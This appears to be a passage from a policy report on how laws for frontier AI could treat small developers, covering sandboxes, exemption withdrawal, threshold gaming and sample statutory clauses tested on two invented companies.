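The act does relax one substantive rule. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if they are developing AI for one of the listed public interests, which include health care and energy but not recruitment. They must keep the data isolated, may not use it to make decisions about the people concerned, and must delete it afterwards.

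### Who can get in

SMEs with an office or branch in the EU have priority in national sandboxes and pay nothing, apart from exceptional costs. Small mid-caps don't get priority, and the draft rules would let authorities charge them a fee. A company with no office or branch in the EU would pay a fee and need a representative there, so the 25-person company would pay if its only office were in California.

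The European Union has also allowed, but not required, the AI Office to open its own sandbox, in which SMEs and small mid-caps would have priority. It would cover systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products, and systems that form part of very large online platforms. There is no sign yet that the Office has opened one.

Few countries have a sandbox running. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), an April note for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had one in operation, with 12 high-risk systems. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced nothing. The Regulatory Review still counted only one in May 2026, though it may have relied on the same source. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists a simulated sandbox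 and a role in a European pilot project. More countries have probably started one since August 2025, but no newer count seems to be available.

Marcelin warns that authorities will have unequal resources and that providers may choose the least strict sandbox. The act makes this more tempting, because participation in one country must have the same legal effect in all the others. In September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes of every kind. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below. The principles wouldn't be binding, so they could do little about a lenient authority.

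### Texas and Utah

The two American schemes go further than the European one by relaxing the rules themselves. Texas created its sandbox in a 2025 act, HB 149, which took effect in January 2026. A company applies to the state's Department of Information Resources with a description of its system, an assessment of the benefits and a plan for dealing with harm. If the state admits it, the company can test without some of the licences it would otherwise need. Neither the attorney general nor any state agency can punish it for breaking a rule the state has waived. The state can't waive the act's own bans, such as the one on AI that encourages suicide.

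Utah's 2024 AI act lets a state office negotiate a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with individual companies. The agreement might lower fines, give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty, or limit when it has to compensate users. It also caps things such as the number of people who may use the product. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews routine prescriptions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

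| | EU | Texas | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | In proportion to the project; officials can extend it | Up to 36 months, longer for good cause | Up to 12 months, with one extension of 12 |
| What it relaxes | Fines, and some limits on reusing personal data | State licences and other rules, but not the act's bans | Whatever the agreement names, such as fines or the time to correct a violation |
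| Reporting | As the plan requires, then an exit report | Every three months: performance, risks and users' feedback | As the agreement requires, and at once if the product harms consumers |
| Participants | 12 systems in Spain, in a count from August 2025 | No count seems to be public | Only a few announced by early 2026 |

Texas's 36 months would be far too long for a frontier developer, since the 25 people could finish nine training runs in that time. Utah's term is safer, and a negotiated agreement can limit the number of users, which determines how much harm a prescription service can do. But negotiating each agreement takes officials' time, which may be one reason Utah has so few.

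Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. It would let companies apply to the White House's science and technology office for relief from federal agencies' rules. Each waiver would last two years, renewable up to a total of ten. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. If a later Congress combined such a scheme with a frontier law, it would need a list of duties that no official could waive, as Texas has for its bans. Otherwise a company could seek up to ten years of relief from incident reporting.

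### The evidence from London

The best evidence on what sandboxes achieve comes from the FCA's scheme. In a 2020 Bank for International Settlements working paper, Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche compared how much money firms raised before and after entering the sandbox with what other firms raised over the same period. After entry, participants raised about 15 per cent more capital than firms that stayed out, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 per cent.

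The FCA chose its participants, which makes the sandbox's effect hard to measure. In the first two rounds it accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of those went on to test. Suppose 60 per cent of strong firms raise money in a given year and 40 per cent of ordinary ones do. If the FCA admitted only strong firms, participants would be 50 per cent more likely to raise money than ordinary firms, even if the sandbox did nothing.

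The economists tried to rule this out. They compared each firm with its own past, which removes any advantage that stays constant over time. They also matched participants with similar firms that never entered, and compared early entrants with firms that entered later and so had also passed the FCA's selection. The results held in both comparisons.

These checks account well for differences in quality but less well for timing. The FCA wanted firms that were ready to test with real customers, and such firms are often about to look for investors anyway. The effect is probably real but smaller than the headline figures.

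The study measures fundraising rather than harm to the firms' customers. The economists think that admission reassured investors and reduced uncertainty about regulation, which benefits the firms. Some critics, according to the Regulatory Review, think that sandboxes make firms look legitimate without dealing with wider risks, and a rise in investment is consistent with that too. For a law on frontier models, the extra fundraising is both a benefit and a risk, since a small laboratory that raises more money can afford a larger training run.

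### Developers who don't volunteer

Every scheme described here is voluntary. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that no provider has to join the European sandbox, which is open to systems of every risk level. A developer whose tests have gone badly has the most reason to stay away, because officials could stop its project and would have a record of the results.

The same self-selection affects what officials learn. National authorities must report on their sandboxes each year and may recommend changes to the AI Act. The blog regards this learning as a central purpose of the act and argues that asking only which rules a sandbox relaxes is too narrow. That is a fair point about products such as recruitment software, where officials need to see how the rules work in practice. But their lessons will come from firms willing to have officials watch, and a drafter shouldn't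 treat those firms as typical.

None of these schemes is designed to cover the training of frontier models. The EU's comes closest on paper, since Article 57 lists training among the activities a sandbox can supervise. But the provision is about AI systems, and a company that is still training a model has few duties under the act beyond notifying the Commission, so it has little reason to seek protection from fines. Texas and Utah have no frontier law whose duties a sandbox could relax, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois don't provide for a sandbox.

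A legislature could still offer one to small frontier developers. With the section numbers used earlier for a delayed duty, the clause might read:

> The Office may admit a developer that has registered under section 5 to supervised testing for up to 12 months. A written plan shall name each model covered and the duties in sections 10 to 20 that the developer may meet late or in part. The Office may not fine the developer for meeting those duties late or in part while it follows the plan in good faith. Sections 5 and 6 (registration and incident reports) apply throughout. The Office may end the testing at any time because of a serious risk, and may use the exit report to supervise the developer.

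The 25-person company could apply before training began and agree on its safety tests with the Office while it waited for chips. The plan names each model because the company could otherwise train two more under the same protection. Supervising each company this way would take a great deal of officials' time, which is feasible only because so few small companies train frontier models. The Office would also need staff or contractors able to test such models. Without them, supervision would consist of reading the company's own reports.

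| Test of the path to oversight | Developer in the EU sandbox | Developer in the Texas or Utah scheme | Developer that doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority knows the developer exists | Yes, from the application | Yes, from the application | Not through the sandbox |
| It hears of incidents | Usually: the draft rules leave the reporting procedure to the plan | Yes in Utah. Texas relies mainly on quarterly reports | Not through the sandbox |
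| It can demand information | Yes, during the project | Yes, as the scheme or agreement provides | Not through the sandbox |
| It can impose fuller duties without a new law | Partly: it can stop the test, and fines apply again afterwards | Partly: it can remove the developer, and the waived rules apply again | Not through the sandbox |

If a developer doesn't apply to the sandbox, oversight depends on the rest of the law. In the three American states, the 25 people could ignore a sandbox and remain as hard to find as before, so the clause requires everyone to register and offers admission as a reward for registering.

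## Writing the route from relief to full duties

A small developer may grow after it registers, so an act needs provisions that move it from relief to full duties. These must cover advance notice, a duty to answer officials that continues after the exemption ends, an override for dangerous or widely used models, withdrawal of relief after an incident, time to adjust, and a way to change the threshold.

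### Notice before the threshold

The EU gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the compute condition. The amendment suggested earlier for the state laws gives a developer 30 days from the start of training. A company has to book thousands of chips well in advance, though, so it could give notice before it begins. A clause might read:

> A developer shall notify the Office at least 30 days before it begins a training run that it expects to use more than 10^25 operations. The notice shall give the developer's name, address and contact person, the expected training compute and the expected end date. A developer shall also notify the Office within five days of unexpectedly passing 10^25 operations, or of finding that a model has a capability listed in Schedule 1. The Office shall keep these notices confidential.

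If the 25 people planned to start training on 1 February 2027, their notice would be due by 2 January, two months earlier than under the 30-day amendment. The confidentiality rule is meant to keep rivals from learning who is about to train a large model.

California came close to requiring notice of new capabilities, but the enacted law has no such duty. Amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in July 2025 would have required a large developer to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached a danger threshold in the company's own safety protocol. A company could have weakened that duty by setting its thresholds high. The clause above avoids this problem because the legislature writes the list, though a company can still report only what it has tested for.

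### Small platforms that still have to answer

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online services that store and spread what their users post. It exempts small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or balance sheet total, from most of the duties that apply specifically to platforms. A small platform doesn't have to run an internal complaints system, for example, or publish its user numbers every six months. It still has to process notices of illegal content, give users reasons when it removes their posts, and alert the authorities to suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety.

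Article 19 keeps one platform duty in force for small firms. If the national regulator or the Commission asks, a small platform must report its average monthly users in the EU and explain how it counted them. When a platform reaches 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission designates it as a very large platform, and the exemption ends however few people the company employs. Four months later, the company must meet the heaviest duties in the act, including yearly risk assessments and outside audits. If a company doesn't report its user numbers, the Commission may rely on other information after giving it ten working days to comment.

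This requires nothing of a small platform until an official asks, but the official has to know which platforms to ask. That is fairly easy, since app-store rankings and traffic estimates show which ones are growing. Finding a model that a company uses only in-house would be much harder, so an AI law needs registration as well.

Officials also have to be able to check the numbers. In early 2024 the messaging company Telegram, which had a tiny staff but too much revenue for the exemption, put its EU users at 41 million. That August the Financial Times reported that the Commission was examining whether the company had counted correctly. A count just under a threshold isn't proof of anything, but it's a good reason to ask for the records behind it. An AI act might provide:

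> Relief under this Act does not affect sections 5 and 6 (registration and incident reports). Within ten days of a request, any developer shall give the Office its estimates of the training compute and monthly users of each of its models, and of its revenue for the year to date, with the records behind them.

A drafter who fully exempts developers below 10^24 operations would apply only the second sentence to them. A university laboratory below that threshold would not have to register, but it would have to answer a letter.

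The override can be a separate clause:

> A developer's relief under this Act ends if the Office finds that one of the developer's models has a capability listed in Schedule 1, or that the developer's models together have more than 20 million monthly users in the country. The Office may test any of the developer's models for this purpose. It must give the developer ten working days to comment before making a finding.

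The user limit, whose figure is illustrative, would apply to a small company whose chatbot suddenly became popular. It would not work for a company that publishes its weights, because nobody can count the people who run copies on their own machines. It would also miss the 25 people if they had only a few hundred customers but a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Those cases depend on the hazard test, which serves the same purpose as REACH's early deadline for carcinogens.

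### Taking an exemption away from a farm

American food-safety law also lets officials end a small producer's relief because of what the producer has done. Under a 2011 act, the FDA sets standards for water, compost, equipment and workers' hygiene on farms that grow fruit and vegetables people usually eat raw. The rule does not cover farms with $25,000 or less a year in produce sales at all.

A larger farm can claim a "qualified exemption" if it meets two conditions, both based on averages over the previous three years. Its food sales must be below $500,000 a year, and more than half of them must go directly to consumers, or to restaurants and shops in the same state or within 275 miles. The law adjusts the dollar limits for inflation. A farm that sells $300,000 of vegetables a year qualifies if it sells $200,000 of them at a farmers' market and to nearby restaurants, and the rest to a supermarket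 distributor. If the distributor's share rose to $200,000 and stayed there, the farm would eventually lose the exemption without having grown. The condition about buyers limits how far a contaminated crop can spread, and the user limit in the AI clause has the same purpose.

An exempt farm files nothing with the FDA. According to AFDO's *Qualified Exemption* (2021), a handout from an association of food and drug officials, the farm must review its eligibility every year and keep records that officials can inspect. It must also display its name and address where it sells its produce, so that someone who falls ill can trace the food. By contrast, a food factory with less than $1 million a year in food sales, again adjusted for inflation, must send the FDA a form every two years attesting that it qualifies and that it either controls its own hazards or complies with state and local food law.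 The FDA can therefore list the exempt factories but not the exempt farms.

According to *Withdrawal of Qualified Exemption* in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, the FDA may withdraw a farm's exemption during an active investigation of a food-borne illness outbreak directly linked to the farm. It may also do so if conduct or conditions at the farm make withdrawal necessary to prevent or limit an outbreak.

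The FDA first sends the farm a letter. The farm has 15 days to reply, and the FDA must consider anything the farm has done to fix the problem. A division director or someone more senior must approve any order withdrawing the exemption, and the order must give reasons. The farm then has 120 days to comply with the full rule, or longer if the FDA agrees. It can appeal within 15 days, but the order stays in force during the appeal unless the head of the FDA suspends it. Any hearing normally takes place within 15 days of the appeal, and the order lapses if the presiding official doesn't decide within 10 more days. A farm gets its exemption back if it fixes the problem, or if it lost the exemption only because of an outbreak that turns out to have come from somewhere else.

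The National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, which advocates for small farms, criticised the FDA's proposed rule for not setting a strong standard of evidence for withdrawal. The current rule gives farms notice and a chance to reply, but it still doesn't specify how much evidence the FDA needs. A farmer could reasonably worry that "conditions associated with your farm" might mean almost anything.

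The FDA seems to have rarely, if ever, withdrawn the exemption. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public count of withdrawals and no public report of a single case. Withdrawals might be rare because small farms that sell locally rarely cause outbreaks large enough for investigators to trace, or because the FDA has better tools in an emergency. The rule lists warning letters, recalls, seizures and injunctions as alternatives the FDA may consider first. A recall takes contaminated lettuce off the shelves within days, whereas withdrawing the exemption mostly affects how the farm grows next year's crop.

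An AI office under the three state laws would have no equivalent of a recall for a small developer's model, so withdrawal would matter more there than it does for farms. It would also have to be faster. The food procedure takes at least 135 days from the first letter to full compliance, and the 25 people can finish a training run in 116. A version for AI might read:

> The Office may withdraw a developer's relief if the Office is investigating a critical safety incident linked to one of the developer's models, if the developer has failed to report such an incident, or if evidence that the Office has disclosed to the developer shows a material risk of such an incident. The Office shall give reasons and allow seven days for a reply. Once the Office issues an order withdrawing relief, the developer shall give the Office access to the model immediately and publish a safety framework within 45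 days. An appeal does not suspend the order. An official who took no part in the order shall decide the appeal within 20 days, or the order lapses. The Office shall restore the relief when the developer has corrected the problem.

The whole process takes 52 days, less than half the length of one training run. The clause requires the Office to disclose its evidence, which partly addresses the farmers' complaint.

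Copying the food rule has a serious drawback because it gives developers a reason not to report incidents. The FDA usually learns of an outbreak from doctors and health departments, so a farm can't keep its exemption by staying quiet. An AI office would often depend on reports from developers, who could lose their relief by reporting. The clause lets the Office withdraw relief from a developer that fails to report, but a developer that thinks nobody will find out may take the risk anyway. The drafter could also tell the Office to treat a prompt and complete report as a reason to leave the relief in place, unless the incident shows that the model is dangerous.

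### What firms do to stay below a threshold

Firms that know a threshold is coming may try not to reach it. The best-known evidence comes from France. In the years studied, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a health and safety committee and a works council with its own budget, and negotiate a formal plan before dismissing ten or more people, among other duties. More than twice as many manufacturing firms had 49 employees as had 50.

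Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what this costs. The number of firms usually falls smoothly as size increases, but France had more firms than expected just below 50 employees, a gap just above 50, and fewer than expected at every larger size. In their model, better managers run bigger firms, and a manager whose ideal size is slightly above 50 weighs the extra profit from growing against the cost of the duties. They calculated what cost would produce the pattern in the data, and estimated that the duties act like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour in firms that cross the threshold.

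The cost per worker is small, but a firm that crosses the threshold pays it for every worker. If each employee costs €40,000 a year, hiring the 50th adds €46,000 in regulatory costs on top of that worker's €40,000. A firm that would gain only a little from the extra worker stops at 49.

The paper estimates that the economy loses 3.4 per cent of GDP if wages are slow to fall, because some workers then become unemployed, and 1.3 per cent if wages adjust fully. Workers bear most of the loss. Small firms gain because they avoid the duties and can hire at lower wages.

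Other economists studying the same bulge have found a much smaller loss. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, treat the duties mainly as a one-off cost, about a year of an average employee's salary, that a firm pays when it first reaches 50 employees. They estimate that removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 per cent. Part of the bulge may also be misreporting. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), at the French statistics office, found that it was much weaker in firms' payroll declarations than in their tax returns, so some firms may have grown past 50 and reported 49. Firms do seem to respond to thresholds, at least on paper, but the harm to the economy is uncertain by a factor of ten.

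There are too few frontier developers to form a distribution, so nobody can repeat the French study on them. Drafters can still apply its reasoning to each kind of threshold.

A revenue threshold of $500 million probably wouldn't keep many AI companies from growing, because a fast-growing company would lose far more in sales by staying below it than it would save in compliance costs. Most French firms near 50 employees were growing slowly, so they gave up little by waiting to grow past that size.

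A company gives up almost nothing by stopping just short of a compute threshold. Suppose that crossing 10^26 operations triggered the illustrative $600,000 framework. The 25 people could train with 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead, saving the $600,000 and another $700,000 in chip rent, and their model would be practically as capable. A French employer who stays at 49 workers, by contrast, gives up what the 50th would have produced. The French estimates may therefore understate how strongly developers would react to a compute threshold that carried expensive duties. California, New York and Illinois mostly avoid this problem because crossing their compute threshold brings only light duties.

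The low notice threshold also helps here. A company that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations has already notified the Office, and it would have to give up nine-tenths of its computing to avoid that. Officials should also be able to compare a developer's count with the records of the company that rented it the chips, since the French payroll data suggest that some firms will find it easier to adjust the count than the training run.

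Giving firms time after they cross a threshold reduces the sudden cost, though some laws give far too much. Since 2020 France has applied many of its staff thresholds only after a firm has been at or above them for five consecutive calendar years, and a single year below restarts the count. In five years the 25 people could finish 15 training runs. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform loses its small-firm status only after exceeding the limits for two consecutive accounting years, and it then keeps the exemption for another 12 months unless the Commission designates it as very large. For a frontier law, the periods should be shorter:

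> A developer that crosses a threshold must comply with sections 5 and 6 at once, publish a safety framework within 90 days, and retain an independent auditor within 180 days if this Act requires one. A developer and its affiliates may use these periods only once. The periods do not apply when relief ends because of a capability in Schedule 1 or a withdrawal order. A developer that falls back below a revenue threshold keeps its fuller duties for two more calendar years.

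The two-year rule prevents a company from moving in and out of the upper tier by shifting sales between years, but it also makes crossing into that tier more burdensome, which may persuade a few slow-growing firms to stay below it. An override based on capability would need its own deadline, and 45 days would match the withdrawal clause.

### Who may move the threshold

Compute thresholds go out of date, so someone must be able to update them. The July 2025 version of California's bill let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation on or before 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. The Assembly committee explained that a new definition could use capability or money instead of compute. This followed advice from the governor's working group that legislators should allow changes to the measure itself as well as the number.

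The Attorney General could use this power only to cover "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. An Attorney General who concluded that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk could not cover them by regulation and had to promptly send the Legislature a proposal instead.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the power. They argued that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who was subject to the law, and that lawmakers shouldn't hand such decisions to bodies without relevant expertise. They also noted that the bill allowed a yearly update but didn't require one, so an Attorney General could wait five years between reviews of the evidence. They suggested that a legislative committee might keep the definition more up to date by reviewing it annually.

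By September, the bill no longer gave the Attorney General the power to adjust its scope. The California State Assembly's analysis lists the removal of this power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The change was easy to miss because the analysis that the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) prepared for the final vote still included the bill author's statement that the Attorney General could adjust the scope.

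*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires California's Department of Technology to assess the evidence every year and recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Only the Legislature can adopt an update, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, though the California Governor's Office (2025) presented the annual review as the law's "responsiveness". The first report is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's register of such reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed yet.

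California mostly lost speed. If the department recommends a lower compute threshold on 1 January 2027, the Legislature would normally pass a bill by that autumn, and it would take effect in January 2028. The 25 people could finish three more training runs in the meantime. A regulation would also have taken months, because California requires a public comment period and a legal review, but the Attorney General wouldn't have needed a majority in both houses. California also lost the duty to alert the Legislature promptly about small developers. The department has to report every year, but the law directs it to focus on frontier developers.

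The change matters less than it seems for the 25-person company. The July draft would not have let the Attorney General add it, because a company with $4 million in sales isn't well-resourced by any ordinary measure of income, though the $70 million from its investors might have made that arguable. Under either version, the company will probably get a framework duty only if a new law imposes one or its revenue grows. The enacted version does improve on the draft by making the yearly review compulsory.

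Legislators had good reasons to keep the threshold in statute. Under the July bill, the Attorney General would have decided which companies were covered and been the only official who could sue them. Companies planning a training run want to know which rules will apply, and a statute changes more slowly and more visibly than a regulation. Voters can also hold legislators responsible for a bad threshold. The argument from expertise is less convincing, since the Department of Technology ordinarily approves and oversees the state's own computer projects.

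The enacted section also requires the department to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as is consistent with the state law's purposes. If Congress adopted a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers, as the June 2026 discussion draft proposed, the department might have to consider recommending one too. A threshold would remove the 25 people from the state law, although the department could argue that this was contrary to the law's purposes.

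A drafter can keep most of the speed and still leave the last word to the legislature:

> The Office shall review the compute thresholds in this Act by 1 March each year and publish its reasons for changing or keeping them. The Office may by regulation set any threshold at no less than one-tenth and no more than ten times the figure in this Act. A regulation takes effect 90 days after publication and lapses after two years unless the Legislature enacts it. Except under sections 5 and 6, a regulation does not apply to a training run that began before its publication.

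With a statutory threshold of 10^26 operations, the Office could choose any figure from 10^25 to 10^27, so companies would know the limits in advance. The clause covers only compute because compute changes quickly. The act can adjust revenue thresholds for inflation automatically, as the food rules do. An automatic formula for compute would be risky because estimates of how fast a compute threshold becomes outdated vary widely.

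The two-year limit replaces the veto that the EU gives its Parliament and Council over the Commission's changes. A federal drafter in the United States couldn't simply copy that veto, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. An expiry date raises no such problem. The limit applies whether the Office lowers the threshold or raises it, so a regulation that released companies from their duties would also lapse after two years unless legislators voted to keep it.

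## Testing a draft on two growing developers

A drafter can apply a law to two invented companies, A and B, one year at a time, to check whether it would let regulators keep track of developers as they grow. A grows in the usual way, with a bigger model and more customers each year.

| Year | Training compute (operations) | Chip rent for the run | Revenue | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 × 10^24 | $2.8 million | $15 million | 40 |
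| 2028 | 6 × 10^25 | $42 million | $120 million | 300 |
| 2029 | 3 × 10^26 | $210 million | $350 million | 700 |
| 2030 | 8 × 10^26 | $560 million | $900 million | 1,500 |

B has 90 staff, has raised $2 billion from investors and earns less than $10 million a year in revenue. It trains its model with 8 × 10^24 operations, which takes a thousand chips about three months and costs $5.6 million at the chip rent used earlier. The model finds and exploits flaws in other people's software as well as the strongest models do.

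To keep the dates simple, each company starts a training run on 1 March every year from 2027 to 2030 and releases the model on 1 October, in the EU and in all three states. B's figures stay the same, no incident happens, and the laws stay as they are in December 2026.

### How realistic the figures are

Mistral, a Paris company, is probably the nearest real match for A. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which falls between the figures for A's first two models. Mistral had roughly 350 staff in September 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. By comparison, the draft's assumption that A's sales grow eightfold in their fastest year is cautious. The assumption about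 A's compute is bolder, because the chip bill rises from about a fifth of revenue to over 60 per cent, so A would need investors throughout.

No single company matches B, but DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory with fewer than 200 staff by press accounts, shows that B's compute figure is possible. In December 2024 it reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six, a common approximation, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. B's money and headcount are realistic too. Reflection AI, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 with about 60 staff, before it had released a frontier model.

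B is odd because it has so much money and trains such a small model. It might spend most of the money on salaries, data and experiments, none of which count as training compute, and keep the final model small so that it is cheap to run. The least certain assumption here is that a run of that size could match the strongest models of 2027 at attacking software. DeepSeek's result was in mathematics and coding, and the leading laboratories have advanced a long way since. But even if a developer like B is impossible in 2027, it becomes more plausible each year as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

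### Developer A under the existing laws

In 2027 A has no duties in any of the three states, because its model uses a twenty-fifth of the compute that would make it a frontier model. The EU does cover A, because its model uses 40 times the compute threshold for general-purpose models. That threshold corresponds to roughly a billion parameters, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A has to publish a summary of its training data by October, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't.

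In 2028, A must notify the Commission because its training run will pass 10^25 operations. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the two-week period can start while a company is still planning, since developers of large models allocate their compute in advance. If A signs for its chips on 15 January, the notice is due on 29 January, a month before training begins. This reading could change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

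A still has no duties in the three states that year. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, A's 2028 model will be about as capable as a model trained with 2.4 × 10^26 operations today, which is more than twice the states' threshold.

A becomes a frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois on 1 March 2029. It publishes its seven-item web page in October and would have to report incidents, but no state can fine it for staying silent. The closest thing to a sanction in California is an injunction, which a member of A's safety staff could ask a court for if A punished her for reporting a danger. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the judge would have to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. New York's office could make A register, using the rulemaking authority that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier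 AI Models* (2026) describes, but it couldn't fine A for refusing.

In 2030, A spends $560 million on chips for a single run and earns $900 million. It stays in the middle tier all year because the states use its 2029 revenue, which was $350 million.

On 1 January 2031 A becomes a large frontier developer, and almost all the duties apply to it at once. It needs a published framework in all three states, a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois, and an Illinois auditor by 1 April. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act's delayed start gives developers time to work out how to fit its duties into their programmes for California and New York, but that delay will have ended three years before A needs it.

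A trains two frontier models in the 22 months between the start of its first frontier run and its first duty, in any state, that carries a fine. If A's 2030 sales arrive evenly, at $75 million a month, they pass $500 million around 20 July. Removing the lag in the revenue test, by counting the current year's sales, would therefore have covered A about five months sooner. The other 17 months come from the threshold itself, so a drafter who fixes only the lag leaves most of the gap.

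### Developer B under the existing laws

B never becomes a frontier developer in the three states, because its training run uses 8 per cent of the compute needed to qualify. Officials would probably have heard of B, since a company that raises $2 billion gets press coverage. But they would have no right to incident reports, no express power under these acts to ask about the model, and no way to impose duties without a new law.

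The New York State Senate's earlier bill came a little closer to covering B. If B had distilled its model from a frontier model, its $5.6 million run would have met the bill's $5 million test for a single model. B would still have needed to spend about $94 million more on models of that kind to meet the $100 million test for total spending.

In the EU, B must publish a training summary in October 2027, like A, and can be penalised if it doesn't. It probably doesn't have to notify anyone, since SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes notification as a duty for the most advanced models. B could argue that its model matches the leading models at one skill but trails them at everything else. If the model could only analyse code, it might not count as general-purpose.

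The Commission could still designate B under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, but B's case would be mixed under the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Its reach would count against designation, because a company with so little revenue is unlikely to have 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Its test results and its model's autonomy would count in favour. However, the Commission would have to see those results first, and B has no obligation to send them.

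### The dates side by side

In the table below, an authority "learns" of a developer when the law requires the developer to send that authority a document. The gap is the longest period in which a developer has or is training a model near the frontier and no authority can fine it for hiding an incident. A's gap can begin only with its 2029 training run. The plain exemption is the one-sentence clause from the section on full exemptions. It is placed in a law like California's and exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

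| Law | Developer | Authority first learns | First duty with a fine | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A | 2031 (public web page from 2029) | 2031 | 22 months |
| California | B | Never | Never | No end |
| New York | A | 2031 (public web page from 2029) | 2031 | 22 months |
| New York | B | Never | Never | No end |
| Illinois | A | 2031 (public web page from 2029) | 2031 | 22 months |
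| Illinois | B | Never | Never | No end |
| EU model tiers | A | 2028 (public training summary from 2027) | 2027 | None |
| EU model tiers | B | Only if the Commission asks (public training summary from 2027) | 2027, but not for incidents | No end, unless the Commission designates the model |
| Plain exemption | A | 2031 | 2031 | 22 months |
| Plain exemption | B | Never | Never | No end |

The plain exemption has the same dates for A as the three state laws. Between 2029 and 2031, the state laws add only the basic duties for a company like A, with no fine for breaking them.

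An exemption based on headcount would handle A better than one based on revenue. If the law exempted firms with fewer than 250 staff, A would lose its relief in 2028 and be subject to every duty when its first frontier run began. B, with 90 staff, would keep its relief permanently.

### A short draft

Two clauses suggested earlier don't work well on B. The threshold for giving notice before training was 10^25 operations, so B would have to give notice only if it tested its model for the dangerous skill and reported the result. The proposed fine of up to 1 per cent of the training cost would be at most $56,000 for B, which is less than it would save by ignoring the law. The draft below lowers the notice threshold and ties the fine to the company's total spending.

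> 1. A developer must notify the Office at least 30 days before it begins training a model if it expects the training to use more than 10^24 operations, counting its own earlier training of the same model. The notice must give the developer's name, address, contact person, expected training compute and total spending in the preceding 12 months. The Office must keep the notice confidential.
>
> 2. A developer that owes a notice must tell the Office within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident or the theft of a model's weights, and within five days of finding that a model has a capability listed in Schedule 1.
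>
> 3. A developer must publish a safety framework within 90 days of beginning to train a frontier model. It may use the Office's short form if its revenue in the preceding calendar year was no more than $500 million. An evaluator accepted by the Office must test each frontier model for the hazards in Part A of Schedule 1.
>
> 4. The Office may test any model and demand records about it. If the Office finds a capability listed in Schedule 1, it may by a reasoned decision apply section 3 to the developer as if the model were a frontier model. The developer has ten working days to comment before the decision and 45 days after it to publish the framework. It may not release the model until it has published the framework.
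>
> 5. A developer that breaches this Act is liable to a civil penalty of up to 1 per cent of its spending in the preceding 12 months.

The definitions matter as much as the clauses. The incident-reporting chapter of California's act defines critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models, as do the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's text. If a drafter copied that definition, B would have nothing to report. The whistleblower part of California's act has better wording, which refers to any foundation model and also counts stolen weights that lead to property damage.

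### What changes for A and B

If the draft takes effect on 1 January 2027, both companies must notify the Office by 30 January, and from then on both can be fined for hiding an incident. An authority learns Company A's name four years earlier than under the state laws.

A's framework is due on 30 May 2029, about 19 months before the state laws would require one. Section 3 keeps the preceding-year revenue test, but uses it only to decide how long A's form is. Because the test lags, A can use a short form for a few extra months, but that is a much smaller problem than staying out of the upper tier for all of 2030, as A would under the state laws.

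B's first year is busier. It finishes training its model in early June 2027 and finds in its own tests on 1 July that the model can break into well-defended networks. It tells the Office by 6 July. If officials take six weeks to repeat the tests and B uses its ten working days to comment, the Office can issue its decision on 1 September. The framework is due by 16 October, so the release may slip by up to 15 days. That delay might matter more than the paperwork to a company competing with rivals.

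The costs below are illustrative, like the earlier ones. They assume $2,000 for a notice, $20,000 a year for a procedure to detect and report incidents, $300,000 a year for a short-form framework (half the cost of a full one) and $200,000 per model for outside tests.

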